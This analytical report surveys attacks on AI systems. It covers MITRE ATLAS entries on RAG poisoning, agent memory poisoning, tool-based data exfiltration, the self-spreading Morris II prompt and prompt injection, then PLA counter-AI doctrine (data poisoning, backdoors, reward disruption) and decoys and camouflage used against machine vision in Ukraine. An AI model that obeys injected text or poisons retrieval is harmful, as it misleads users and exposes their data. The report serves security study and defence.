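According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), the spring 2025 additions to ATLAS included four techniques against retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker who plants a document among those the model searches can change its answers without altering the model itself. MITRE calls this "RAG poisoning", but it is closer to evasion than to data poisoning because the attack happens after the model is trained. The case studies include a hijacked financial transaction and Morris II, a prompt that spreads copies of itself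 from one AI system to another.

The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, developed with the security company Zenity. All concern agents, language models or the data services they use. Some plant false information in an agent's memory, and another makes the agent send out data through its own tools. CyberDefenders point out that deceiving an agent can do more harm than deceiving a classifier, because the agent may act on its mistake rather than just give a wrong label.

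In February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced a study of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without constant supervision. MITRE's researchers mapped each attack to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one could stop several attacks at once.

These entries matter to armed forces too. Analysts already query language models in Maven, and an enemy who expected this could try to plant misleading reports where the models would find them. But the growth mainly reflects what companies are installing, and it provides little information about the cameras and radars that find targets.

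Users also disagree about what ATLAS lacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises gaps in its coverage of agents and of attacks that combine text, images or sound. The *MITRE ATLAS* guide objects that the catalogue still leans towards older kinds of machine learning, and that this can overwhelm a team that only builds on someone else's language model.

### How incidents reach the catalogue

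Outside organisations can propose case studies, and MITRE decides which to accept. The security company Trend Micro submitted one about an attack on AI systems through cloud software, and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020.

Contributing has since become easier. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe new submission tools, monthly releases and a "rapid response" report for major incidents. They thank 16 contributors to a project that began in 2024. The list includes five banks, several security companies and Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defence contractor, but no armed forces.

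A victim may not want publicity. In 2023 MITRE said it was also building on its experience with protected or anonymised reporting, which lets an organisation warn others without identifying itself. In March that year, MITRE started a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI systems. Armed forces could use such confidential channels to share incidents that will never appear on the website, but outsiders can't tell how much they do.

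### Who gains from a public catalogue

ATLAS mostly describes attacks that researchers have published or criminals have used. Before it existed, these descriptions were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks. Collecting them saves both attackers and defenders time, but it helps defenders more because they have to consider every method, while an attacker needs only one that works.

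ATLAS also draws attention to gaps in security. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. According to CyberDefenders, most teams don't record the queries people send to their models, so they wouldn't notice someone copying a model.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, used the catalogue to automate part of a security risk assessment. An assessor scores a project's security controls from 0 to 3, and a program uses ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations to calculate how feasible each attack remains. The researchers tried this on five open-source projects, then recalculated the results as if a chosen set of controls were as strong as possible. The number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from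 2 to 9 for one project and from 0 to 9 for another. The worst remaining risk did not change, because it depended on controls outside the set.

Nobody attacked the projects, so these figures show what the program would calculate if the controls improved, not how many attacks would fail. The method also assumes that the mitigations work, which GARD's reference tests give some reason to doubt.

The case against publication is stronger for ready-made code than for descriptions of attacks. In 2023 MITRE released software that carries out some ATLAS techniques automatically, so that defenders can practise against them. Cunningham and Dotter describe plans to release more, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, in which the attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads. Like the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, such code helps unskilled attackers most. Nobody appears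 to have measured how often attackers use ATLAS, so any judgement about publication rests on reasoning about incentives. For civilian systems, defenders probably gain more than attackers do.

Armed forces benefit less from ATLAS. Cisco's report notes that it relies on documented attacks rather than possible future ones. A capable state's best attacks will be undocumented, so an army that has prepared for everything in the catalogue may still be vulnerable to them.

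This doesn't make publication harmful to the army, because a general description reveals little about any particular weapon. An enemy who reads in ATLAS that printed patterns can deceive a face-recognition service still doesn't know which pattern, if any, would stop an American vehicle. The US government seems to accept this distinction between general descriptions and details of particular weapons. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and invited public comments until December 18, while DARPA controls what SABER's contractors may publish.

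## China's doctrine of counter-AI warfare

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) openly discuss how to attack an enemy army's AI, whereas Western catalogues of attacks on AI deal mostly with companies' systems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes the PLA's modernisation as three overlapping phases: mechanisation, "informatisation" (networks and precision weapons), and "intelligentisation" (building AI into operations). An army that expects AI to be central to war has reason to target its enemy's AI.

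In May 2020, PLA Daily (2020), the army's official newspaper, printed a commentary on the general risks of military AI. It said that breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when they meet "toxic data". On May 20, 2025, the newspaper ran an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie about using such weaknesses against an opponent, titled "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" in translation. According to Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, the article predicts that adversaries such as the United States will depend heavily on AI and calls for ways to disrupt their algorithms and decisions.

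The South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) quoted Lyle Goldstein, an American scholar of China, as saying that the PLA had been moving quickly towards such tactics. He said the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan to fill the waters around Taiwan with drones had been "wake-up calls" for the PLA.

"Doctrine" is a slightly generous term here, because the public sources are newspaper articles and journal papers rather than field manuals or orders. The articles are good evidence of what the army wants its officers to think about, but weak evidence of what its units can do. SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), a study of Chinese military writing on the related subject of using algorithms to influence people's minds, warns that there is often a significant gap between PLA doctrine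 and how effective its capabilities are. The army may also have secret abilities that the articles don't mention.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

Defense One gives the fullest account in English of the PLA's counter-AI doctrine. PLA Daily argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Chinese writers distinguish "soft kill", which makes a system err or stall, from "hard kill", which disables it with weapons or hacking.

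Counter-data operations target the enemy's training data and what its sensors pick up. Troops might add junk or corrupted examples to the enemy's data. They might also use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and even imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. The category includes both data poisoning, which is counter-AI in the strict sense, and disguises that would often fool a human analyst too.

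Counter-algorithm operations use crafted inputs and logical tricks against the model itself. One method disrupts the model's "reward" signals, the scores that some models learn to maximise by trial and error. For example, a search drone might earn points for approaching signs of a target, and false signs could keep it circling an empty valley. Most models stop learning once an army deploys them, so this would work mainly against software that still calculates such a score in the field.

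Other PLA commentary advises planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre in ways the enemy's models were not trained to predict. Unusual manoeuvres need no special equipment, but the commander has to know which patterns the models can predict. If he guesses wrong, he gives up a sensible route without gaining any advantage.

Attacks on computing power can be hard or soft. A hard attack uses a missile or a cyberattack against a data centre or the links to it. This could cripple a large planning system, but a drone that runs its model on board would keep flying. A soft attack floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's limited computing power and slow its decisions.

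Whether noise can overload a system depends on its software. A typical image model does about the same amount of calculation on a frame whether it shows one vehicle or a hundred. A tracking program is easier to overload because it has to compare new detections with the objects it already follows. In the simplest design, 50 detections and 50 known objects require 2,500 comparisons, while 500 of each require 250,000. False targets would probably overload the tracking program, or the people reviewing its output, well before they slowed the image model.

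Hard kill is almost entirely a matter of attacking computing power, since data and algorithms exist only on the machines that store and run them. For soft kill, Defense One cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks on models. "Reversal" could mean swapping the labels on training data, or working backwards from a model's answers to the data behind them. The other methods are standard in the open literature, and NIST's catalogue covers them all.

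The advice to attack everything at once makes sense because several attacks are more likely to produce a success than one. If three attacks each have an independent 30% chance of defeating a system, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The attacks can also help each other. Many defences against deception, such as checking noisy copies of each picture or comparing several sensors, need spare computing power, and an overloaded system may have to drop them.

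But some combinations conflict. If an army has spent years planting a backdoor in an enemy's targeting model, bombing the data centre that runs the model wastes that work. Heavy jamming warns the enemy not to trust its screens, which ruins a covert deception but helps an attacker who wants to destroy that trust. A commander would have to choose between deceiving the enemy's AI and disabling it, and the summaries of the doctrine contain no rule for choosing.

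### The ambush at Zhurihe

The best-known example of the doctrine in practice is the Gobi Desert exercise mentioned earlier, held at the Zhurihe training ground. In Chinese exercises, Red is the home side and Blue plays the enemy, the reverse of the usual American colours. Defense One does not give a date for the exercise.

Blue attacked at night, using sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and fired in waves at what it took to be Red's artillery. Smoke rose from the targets, and Blue appeared to have destroyed them. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The Red commander explained that he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins", meaning false signatures of units and troops. Blue had fired at these, and each shot had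 revealed the position of one of its guns to Red.

Most of this sequence is old-fashioned artillery fighting. Armies have long used dummy guns to draw fire, and a gun that fires reveals its position whether a person or software chose the target. The AI could have affected only Blue's choice of targets, but the account omits what the software contributed to that choice, whether people approved it, and how many of Blue's shots hit decoys.

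A second run, with human analysts in place of the software, could separate the effect of fooling AI from ordinary deception. Suppose Red puts out ten decoys and Blue fires at eight of them when it uses the software. If analysts working from the same sensor feeds fired at seven, only one of the eight errors would be due to AI. If they fired at two, six would be. Nothing published about Zhurihe allows this comparison, so the share of errors that came from fooling AI could be anywhere from none to nearly all. The decoys sound like the kind that would also fool people, especially at night, which makes a small share more likely.

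AI could have made the defeat worse even if it was no easier to fool than a person. Software that proposes targets quickly lets more guns fire before anyone notices that the first targets were dummies. With slower targeting, Blue might have exposed a few guns and then stopped. This is speculation about Zhurihe, but the same risk would apply to any force that uses AI mainly for speed.

The exercise is evidence that the PLA rehearses deception against a force with AI-assisted targeting, and perhaps that the PLA's own targeting can fail badly. It is poor evidence of how American systems would perform, because Blue's equipment was Chinese, the controllers decided what counted as destroyed, and the explanation came from the winning commander. The PLA also holds many exercises, so its press can choose to report ones that support the lesson it wants to teach.

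Defense One's other examples are more modest. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, and pilots had to tell them apart. PLA air-defence units prioritise training against aircraft approaching at very low altitude, a problem that Chinese studies link to decoys and false signatures. A 2024 study proposes a way for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. All of these prepare Chinese forces to see through deception, which suggests that the PLA is at least as concerned with being deceived as with deceiving others.

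### Teaching officers to overrule the machine

In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data. According to Defense One, the newspaper recommended training commanders to judge when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. Instructors add deception to simulations and run war games in which people and software work together, so that officers practise spotting bad advice.

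Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between officers and their AI tools. In some war games, software imitates the enemy's behaviour and quickly proposes plans, and instructors can see when an officer rejects a wrong plan and ask why. New guidance also sets rules for how units collect, label and track data, and the results count towards performance scores. The official position is that people stay in charge. Lieutenant General He Lei argued in 2024 for tight limits on AI in war and said that humans must make life-and-death decisions.

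PLA Daily was still covering the subject in December 2026. Its article *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How can skill in command meet the challenge of algorithms?", 2026) credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, but says people should be the ones to understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear final responsibility.

Training officers to doubt AI systems is hard because they can also doubt good advice. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An officer who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes. A more sceptical officer catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 9 of the 90 good recommendations. If every such rejection is a mistake, she makes 11 mistakes, including the 2 errors she missed.

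In an exercise where deception makes 50 of the 100 recommendations wrong, the trusting officer makes 50 mistakes and the sceptical one makes 10 + 5 = 15. The exercise rewards a level of suspicion that would do slight harm on an ordinary day. Whether the training helps in war depends on how often the enemy deceives the system, which nobody can know in advance. Instructors would need to record how often officers reject correct advice as well as how often they catch errors, because the enemy also benefits when officers ignore a working system.

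FPRI (2025) argues that China is using AI, including detailed war-gaming platforms and predictive models, as a substitute for the combat experience its forces lack, and that relying on AI in command brings significant risks. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the PLA's requests to suppliers, finds that the PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If both are right, the PLA is relying on officers whose judgement it doubts to catch the software's errors.

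Morris and his co-authors found the same tension in PLA Daily articles from May 2025. Many officers still prefer intuition to data, while some rely so heavily on automated systems that they would struggle if the systems failed. The articles call for officers to use more data but depend less on the machines that process it. Brigade commanders have to manage both changes, though their staff often lack the skills for them.

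There is good evidence that the PLA sees over-reliance as a problem and has ideas for training against it. None of the accounts includes results, such as whether trained officers catch false recommendations more often than untrained ones.

### What Chinese research papers add

Military papers that discuss counter-AI are often conceptual. *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* (Tong and Huang, 2024), a paper from a research institute in Chongqing on attack and defence in "intelligent warfare", analyses how intelligent attack relates to intelligent defence and how machine intelligence relates to human work. It draws lessons for building forces but reports no test of an attack. Papers like this show that engineers are thinking about the problem, much as the newspaper articles show that officers are.

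Technical claims also appear in the civilian press. *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a China Youth Daily feature on attack and defence in data, reports research findings that polluting 2–3% of a large model's data may be enough to make it mistake a wolf for a sheep. The article does not name the model or the experiment, and an army trying this would face the same obstacles as in the red-star plan. Its interviewees worry about medical AI and companies that plant advertising in chatbots' answers.

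Even a careful laboratory result is little evidence by itself of how an attack would work on the battlefield, as RAND's team found when it tested its patches in the desert. To show that a weapon was usable, a Chinese paper would have to report a similar outdoor test with a model the researchers hadn't trained on the same scenes. It would also be odd for the PLA to publish such a success in detail.

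Chinese specialists say that realistic testing is a weak point. *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI resilience, defines resilience as a system's ability to stay stable, resist attack, recover and improve. It finds that the field lacks top-level planning, does not use real scenarios in its evaluations, and pays too little attention to large models. The review covers AI in critical infrastructure, and military laboratories may have better facilities. But Chinese defence experts quoted by CSET have similar worries about military AI's trustworthiness, data, sensors, and testing and evaluation. The Pentagon also lacked realistic testing when it started SABER.

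Chinascope, which translates and summarises Chinese media, describes a People's Daily Online article of January 1, 2026, on AI-guided electronic warfare. The article says such attacks can lead an opponent to waste its fire on decoys while the real forces get through. It also recommends defences, including radio links that keep changing frequency, spare communication routes and AI-generated decoys. It concludes that this kind of warfare is moving from experimental theory to active deployment.

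South China Morning Post's *'New form of war'* (2026) reported in May on a Chinese team that envisions a future "self-evolving" network, in which AI would learn continuously from its surroundings and rearrange a whole force's use of radio and radar. Because the network would never stop learning, an enemy would always have an opening for data poisoning. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that experts still could not tell how far China had got with military AI, despite its public displays of autonomous drones, naval weapons and "robot dogs".

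### Camouflage, decoys and test software for sale

Chinese companies sell equipment that fits the doctrine. The table lists the products that Defense One names, with a judgement on whether each one works only against machine-learning models.

| Company | What it sells | Specific to machine learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huaqin Technology | Camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors | No |
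| Yangzhou Spark | Nets, suits, coatings, smoke generators, signature simulators, radar reflectors | No |
| JX Gauss | Inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts | No |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | False target signals, radar decoy rounds, simulators that replay enemy signals | No |
| Balu Electronics | Simulators of communications jamming and multi-target interference | No |
| Tencent Cloud | Red-team programme for large models, filters for their inputs and outputs | Yes, for defence |
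| Qi'anxin | Simulated attacks on models, monitoring for tampering | Yes, for defence |
| RealAI | RealSafe, which automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model | Yes, for testing |

Everything in the first five rows would have sold before armies used AI, but it may still work against a model. For example, Yangzhou Spark sells radar reflectors, and reflectors misled RAND's simulated detector until the team retrained it.

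The software in the last three rows is closer to counter-AI in the strict sense, though its makers sell it as protection. Defense One argues that these tools also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. That is true of RealSafe, but it is equally true of IBM's free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the products are weak evidence of a special Chinese ability. They do show that China has engineers whose job is to attack models, and the PLA could hire or consult them.

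A company's sales page doesn't show whether the PLA buys the product or whether the product works. Purchase requests are a better guide to what the army wants, though they describe things it does not yet have enough of. In the requests that CSET studied, the emphasis was on countering American advantages. Many were for ways to detect US ships and submarines or to counteract US systems in space. Others were for tools to detect deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI, and to generate them for psychological warfare against people.

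### Weaknesses on the Chinese side

The PLA has its own problems with data, algorithms and computing power, the three elements of its scheme. On October 13, 2026, China Military Online carried *研究军事、研究战争、研究打仗丨找准智能化条件下数据治理着力点*, an article first published in PLA Daily, in which three PLA writers describe military data with mismatched formats, differing technical standards and old systems that are hard to connect. They say much historical material with value for combat lies "asleep" in archives where AI systems cannot use it. They also want to fix shortfalls in computing power with a shared pool of machines that would give real-time command tasks the fastest connections.

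The article is about efficiency, but two of its proposals would also help against deception. One is to compare data from several sources to reduce AI misjudgements. The other is to keep records of where data came from, where it went and who was responsible, which would make a corrupted batch easier to trace and remove.

Breaking down the barriers between departments also makes data poisoning more dangerous. If all branches train on the same pool of data, a poisoned batch can reach every model instead of harming only one branch. The paper calls for a balance between data flow and security but doesn't specify where it lies. It also proposes training military models on records from past exercises, which could teach them patterns that hold only in exercises.

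American analysts also see integration as the difficult part. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), highlights it as the key to the PLA's goals for AI. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), or "Military rules before algorithms", similarly argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat power. It says that firearms, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone.

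China's lag in military AI may make counter-AI warfare more attractive to it. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, Chai and Hsieh (2024), two analysts at a Taiwanese defence institute, judged that China could not soon reverse its lag behind the United States, partly because of American restrictions on technology, but that the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular areas or combining existing equipment in new ways. Decoys, coatings and jammers suit that approach well because they need no advanced chips and become more useful as the opponent relies more on automated targeting.

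The PLA's opponents can use the same reasoning. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article by Chang in a Taiwanese navy journal, describes two Chinese AI decision systems whose names translate roughly as "War Skull" and "Prophet". Chang writes that such systems can fill in the missing parts of a battlefield picture, which could expose ships that Taiwan's navy is trying to hide. He urges the navy to develop data pollution and tactical decoys against them. Software that predicts where ships will hide presumably learns from where they have gone before, so the navy could start misleading it in peacetime by varying its routes or staging false ones.

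## Decoys and automated targeting in the Russia-Ukraine war

Unlike China's army, which rehearses deception in exercises, Russia and Ukraine use it in combat, mostly against radar, heat sensors or people. Only some of the weapons in this war rely on machine vision enough for an enemy to gain much by fooling it.

### Which weapons use machine vision

The best-documented examples are Ukraine's "mid-range strike" drones, which attack Russian supply trucks far behind the front. Altman (2026) interviewed an anonymous officer of First Corps Azov, the National Guard unit that developed the tactic, for *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. His corps modifies cheap drones such as the American-made Hornet, which normally flies up to 50 kilometres, to reach targets 250 kilometres away. Software helps the operator navigate, identifies vehicle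 types and steers the drone on its final approach. It could also choose and hit a target by itself, but the officer said the operator usually decides whether to strike, because the corps doesn't want to rely too heavily on AI.

Ukraine's defence ministry credits AI with letting its long-range drones work under heavy jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't separate trucks that software found from those an operator spotted.

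Most other drones depend more on people. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) describes them as using only elements of machine vision and still needing an operator. The University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) likewise notes that remote operators still fly battlefield drones. A trick that fools only software can therefore work mainly while a drone is searching and nobody is watching its video, or in the last seconds of an attack if jamming has cut its link to the operator.

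### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that it builds as the Geran-2. Since 2024, Russia has launched Shaheds together with unarmed decoys, mainly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya ("parody"). Both are smaller than a Shahed but look similar on radar because they carry a Luneburg lens. Ukrainian News describes the lens as a sphere partly covered with foil. The sphere focuses incoming radar waves on its far side, where the foil reflects them back toward the radar.

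Radar engineers measure the strength of an echo as an area, called the radar cross-section. For an ideal lens it is:

σ = 4π³r⁴ / λ²

Here r is the radius of the ball and λ is the radar's wavelength. As an illustration, a ball 10 centimetres across has a cross-section of about 0.86 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, roughly 110 times the area of its outline. Doubling the ball's width makes the echo 16 times stronger. This is why a small part is enough to make a small aircraft look big on radar.

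Estimates of decoys' share of Russian drones are mostly close to half. *Even Russian decoy drones contain Western electronics* (Glavnoe, 2024), citing Ukrainian military intelligence, puts it at about half of more than 2,000 drones in October 2024. Re: Russia (2025) gave a similar share in July 2025. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports 50%, but links to a report in which Ukraine's Air Force spokesman puts the share at about 40%.

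Mixing decoys with armed drones makes official results hard to interpret. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) describes a raid on the night before November 1, in which the Air Force counted Shaheds and decoys together. By morning it had shot down 371 of the 433, or 86%, and more than 40 were still in the air. If half of the 433 were decoys, Ukraine had shot down between 71% and 100% of the armed drones, depending on how many of the 62 not shot down were armed.

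### What a decoy costs each side

The exchange ratio compares what the defender spends with what the attacker spends:

exchange ratio = price of the interceptors used / price of the decoy

Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500. If one Sting destroys a $10,000 decoy, Ukraine spends 25 cents for every dollar Russia spends. If only one Sting in four hits, the two sides spend the same. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Even a $300,000 missile would cost 30 times as much as the decoy.

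The $10,000 figure is an upper limit, and the decoys may cost much less. Ukrainian News puts the electronics in a Gerbera at no more than $100–200. Even a Sting that never missed would only break even against a decoy that cost $2,500. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* omits cost-exchange calculations because the data on interceptors were not specific enough. It also cites estimates for a Shahed from $20,000 to about $80,000.

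The ratio also leaves out the decoy's main benefit, protecting the armed drones around it. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* gives an estimated price of $50,000 for a Shahed. At that price, $5 million buys either 100 Shaheds or 83 Shaheds and 83 decoys at $10,000 each. If defenders could shoot down 80 drones in a night, 20 of the 100 Shaheds would get through. In the mixed raid, defenders who couldn't tell the drones apart would hit about 40 Shaheds and 40 decoys, and about 43 Shaheds would get through. Defenders who could tell them apart would hit 80 Shaheds, and three would get through.

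Some decoys are useful even when they fail to draw fire. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes one with a live camera, which can show Russia the location of Ukraine's air defences just before the decoy crashes.

None of this is counter-AI in the strict sense, because the lens produces a real echo that any radar would pick up, with or without a learned model to interpret it, and a human operator sees the same thing. In an interview with the think tank CEPA, the analyst Samuel Bendett said that telling real drones from fake ones during an attack was extremely difficult. He thought machine learning could eventually do it using a drone's size, motor sound and flight pattern. Since he was describing a future system, the decoys' early success is poor evidence that they can fool a learned model.

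A drone's speed is easier to fake than its size or engine noise. Ukrinform reported in September 2026 that Russia's jet-powered drones may slow to about 170 kilometres an hour, so a model that relied on speed could confuse them with slower types. Hiding a difference in size or engine noise would require changes to the decoy itself.

### The tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite picture from August 28, 2023 showed a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base, with tyres on its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres broke up the aircraft's heat signature to confuse cruise missiles that identify targets by matching images, but said their effectiveness was unknown.

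A year later, The War Zone treated the theory as settled in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, and the headline added that the US military had confirmed it. The evidence was a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a CSIS discussion in September 2024. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

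Moore was describing how models fail. In the quoted remarks, she cited no intelligence about Russia's intentions and no missile test. Later reports went further. Oleniak, in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, attributed to her a statement about what the Russians believed. In June 2026, Newdick, in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, again wrote that a senior US military technologist had confirmed the theory. These reports all rest on the same remark, so they don't add independent evidence.

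Russia has never explained the tyres on its aircraft, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, but some circumstantial evidence suggests they were meant to deceive. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which find their targets with an infrared camera, and Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. Paint can't protect anything from an explosion, so Russia was probably trying to mislead some kind of imaging sensor.

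That sensor may not have used machine learning. An image-matching missile can compare its camera's view with a stored picture of the target using a formula that engineers wrote, without having to learn from examples. Tyres could still spoil the match, but they would count as counter-AI only against a weapon with a trained model of the kind Moore described, since a person would still recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

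Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same missile against aircraft with and without tyres. SlashGear notes that the tyres did not help in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, but attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the raid. Tyres are cheap and Russia thought them worth trying, but this evidence does not show how well they work.

### Striped trucks

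A clearer attempt to counter AI appeared in late spring 2026, when pictures of Russian army trucks painted with white stripes or leaf-like swirls spread on social media. Newdick compares the patterns to the "dazzle" paint that Britain put on ships from 1917 to make their course and speed harder to judge through a periscope. The paint makes the trucks much easier for people to spot, so it could help mainly against a model that has learned what a truck normally looks like.

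Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the pictures in the model's training data. The Modern War Institute's hypothetical repainted tanks would work the same way.

There is little evidence on whether the stripes work. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised to hit the "zebras" anyway, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, but he would have reason to say so even if the paint was causing trouble. Charter 97 (2026) quoted a Russian military channel that had shown the camouflage to the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which recognised both the truck and the attempt to disguise it. But large chatbots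 differ greatly from the smaller models that fit on a cheap drone, and a clear photograph is an easier test than a moving truck seen from the air.

How well the camouflage works also depends on the quality of the drone's sensors and software, and on whether the drone combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one, according to an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Newdick thinks infrared cameras may not be affected.

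The stripes make trucks harder for software to notice but easier for people, so their value depends on whether software or a person is searching. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone's software notices 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, while an operator watching the video notices 50% of plain trucks and 70% of striped ones. The paint then reduces the number of trucks found only if software alone does more than a third of the searching. The paint should therefore become more useful as Ukraine automates more of the search.

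The Azov officer told Altman that, besides using paint, Russia was hanging nets over roads and posting men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical ones. He said in June that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet, but he expected that this could change within a month or so.

### Maurin's proposal

Édouard Maurin wants armies to design their deception for the enemy's software as well as its commanders. On January 5, 2025, he was in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and didn't know which side held a nearby trench. He knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he made a call pretending to be inside the trench. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner, which revealed who held the trench.

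Maurin's essay, which the defence website War on the Rocks published on October 22, 2026, extends this idea to automated targeting. He argues that deception should target every step from sensing to the decision to strike, as well as the speed of the whole chain. He would judge its success by whether the enemy spends more on a decoy than the deceiver did, and whether the deceiver gains freedom to act.

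For example, a group of transmitters could imitate the radio traffic of a headquarters. Enemy software might classify the signals as a headquarters and add it to a list of targets. Even if an analyst later rejected it, the enemy would have spent time on it and perhaps sent a drone to look. But a program that combines data from several sensors might detect that the supposed headquarters has no vehicles and gives off no heat. This supports Maurin's other recommendation, that units from the smallest section up to a corps coordinate their deception so that the false signals are consistent.

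The essay offers no evidence that this works against a model. The fake call fooled people, and Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. His combat experience makes him a good witness to what deceived Russian soldiers at Pokrovsk, but not to how a classifier would respond. He also discloses a commercial interest as the founder of Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate military signatures.

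The Pentagon is interested in a similar approach. It has asked suppliers for decoy phones that would imitate real people and fool enemy AI, Peck (2026) reported in September in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*.

### When the enemy trains on the decoy

Maurin acknowledges that a decoy may work only the first few times. Once the enemy has confirmed examples, it can label them as fakes and retrain its model to recognise them, as RAND's team did with radar reflectors. Flying decoys supply such examples quickly. If Russia launched about 1,000 of them in October 2024, Ukraine could have recorded up to 1,000 flights that month and used the wreckage from many of them to identify which recordings came from decoys. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in Russian trenches. Ground decoys like these can be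 identified as fakes only if someone gets a close look.

Even with a well-trained model, the defender faces a hard choice. Suppose the model learns to recognise a motor sound that 90% of decoys make but only 5% of Shaheds do. In a raid with 500 of each, it would flag 450 decoys and 25 Shaheds. Ignoring everything flagged would save 475 interceptors but let 25 warheads through. Ukraine could instead send cheap Stings after the flagged drones and keep its missiles for the rest. Russia could respond by putting warheads on some decoys, so that even a correctly identified decoy might be dangerous.

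A disguise that the enemy recognises can be worse than none. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train its drones to seek out striped trucks, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Russia would then have to repaint the trucks. Humphreys expects this cycle to continue, with each pattern working only until the other side retrains its model on thousands of new pictures.

How long a disguise stays useful depends on which side adapts faster. If Russia introduces a new pattern every month and Ukraine needs a week to retrain its model, each pattern works for about a quarter of the time it is in use. If retraining takes six months, the model is always out of date. Moore gave six months as an example of a delay that would make work on computer vision almost pointless, and she wanted users near the front to be able to label new pictures themselves. The Azov officer similarly told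 Altman that everything can change in three months and that every unit should have its own drone laboratory.

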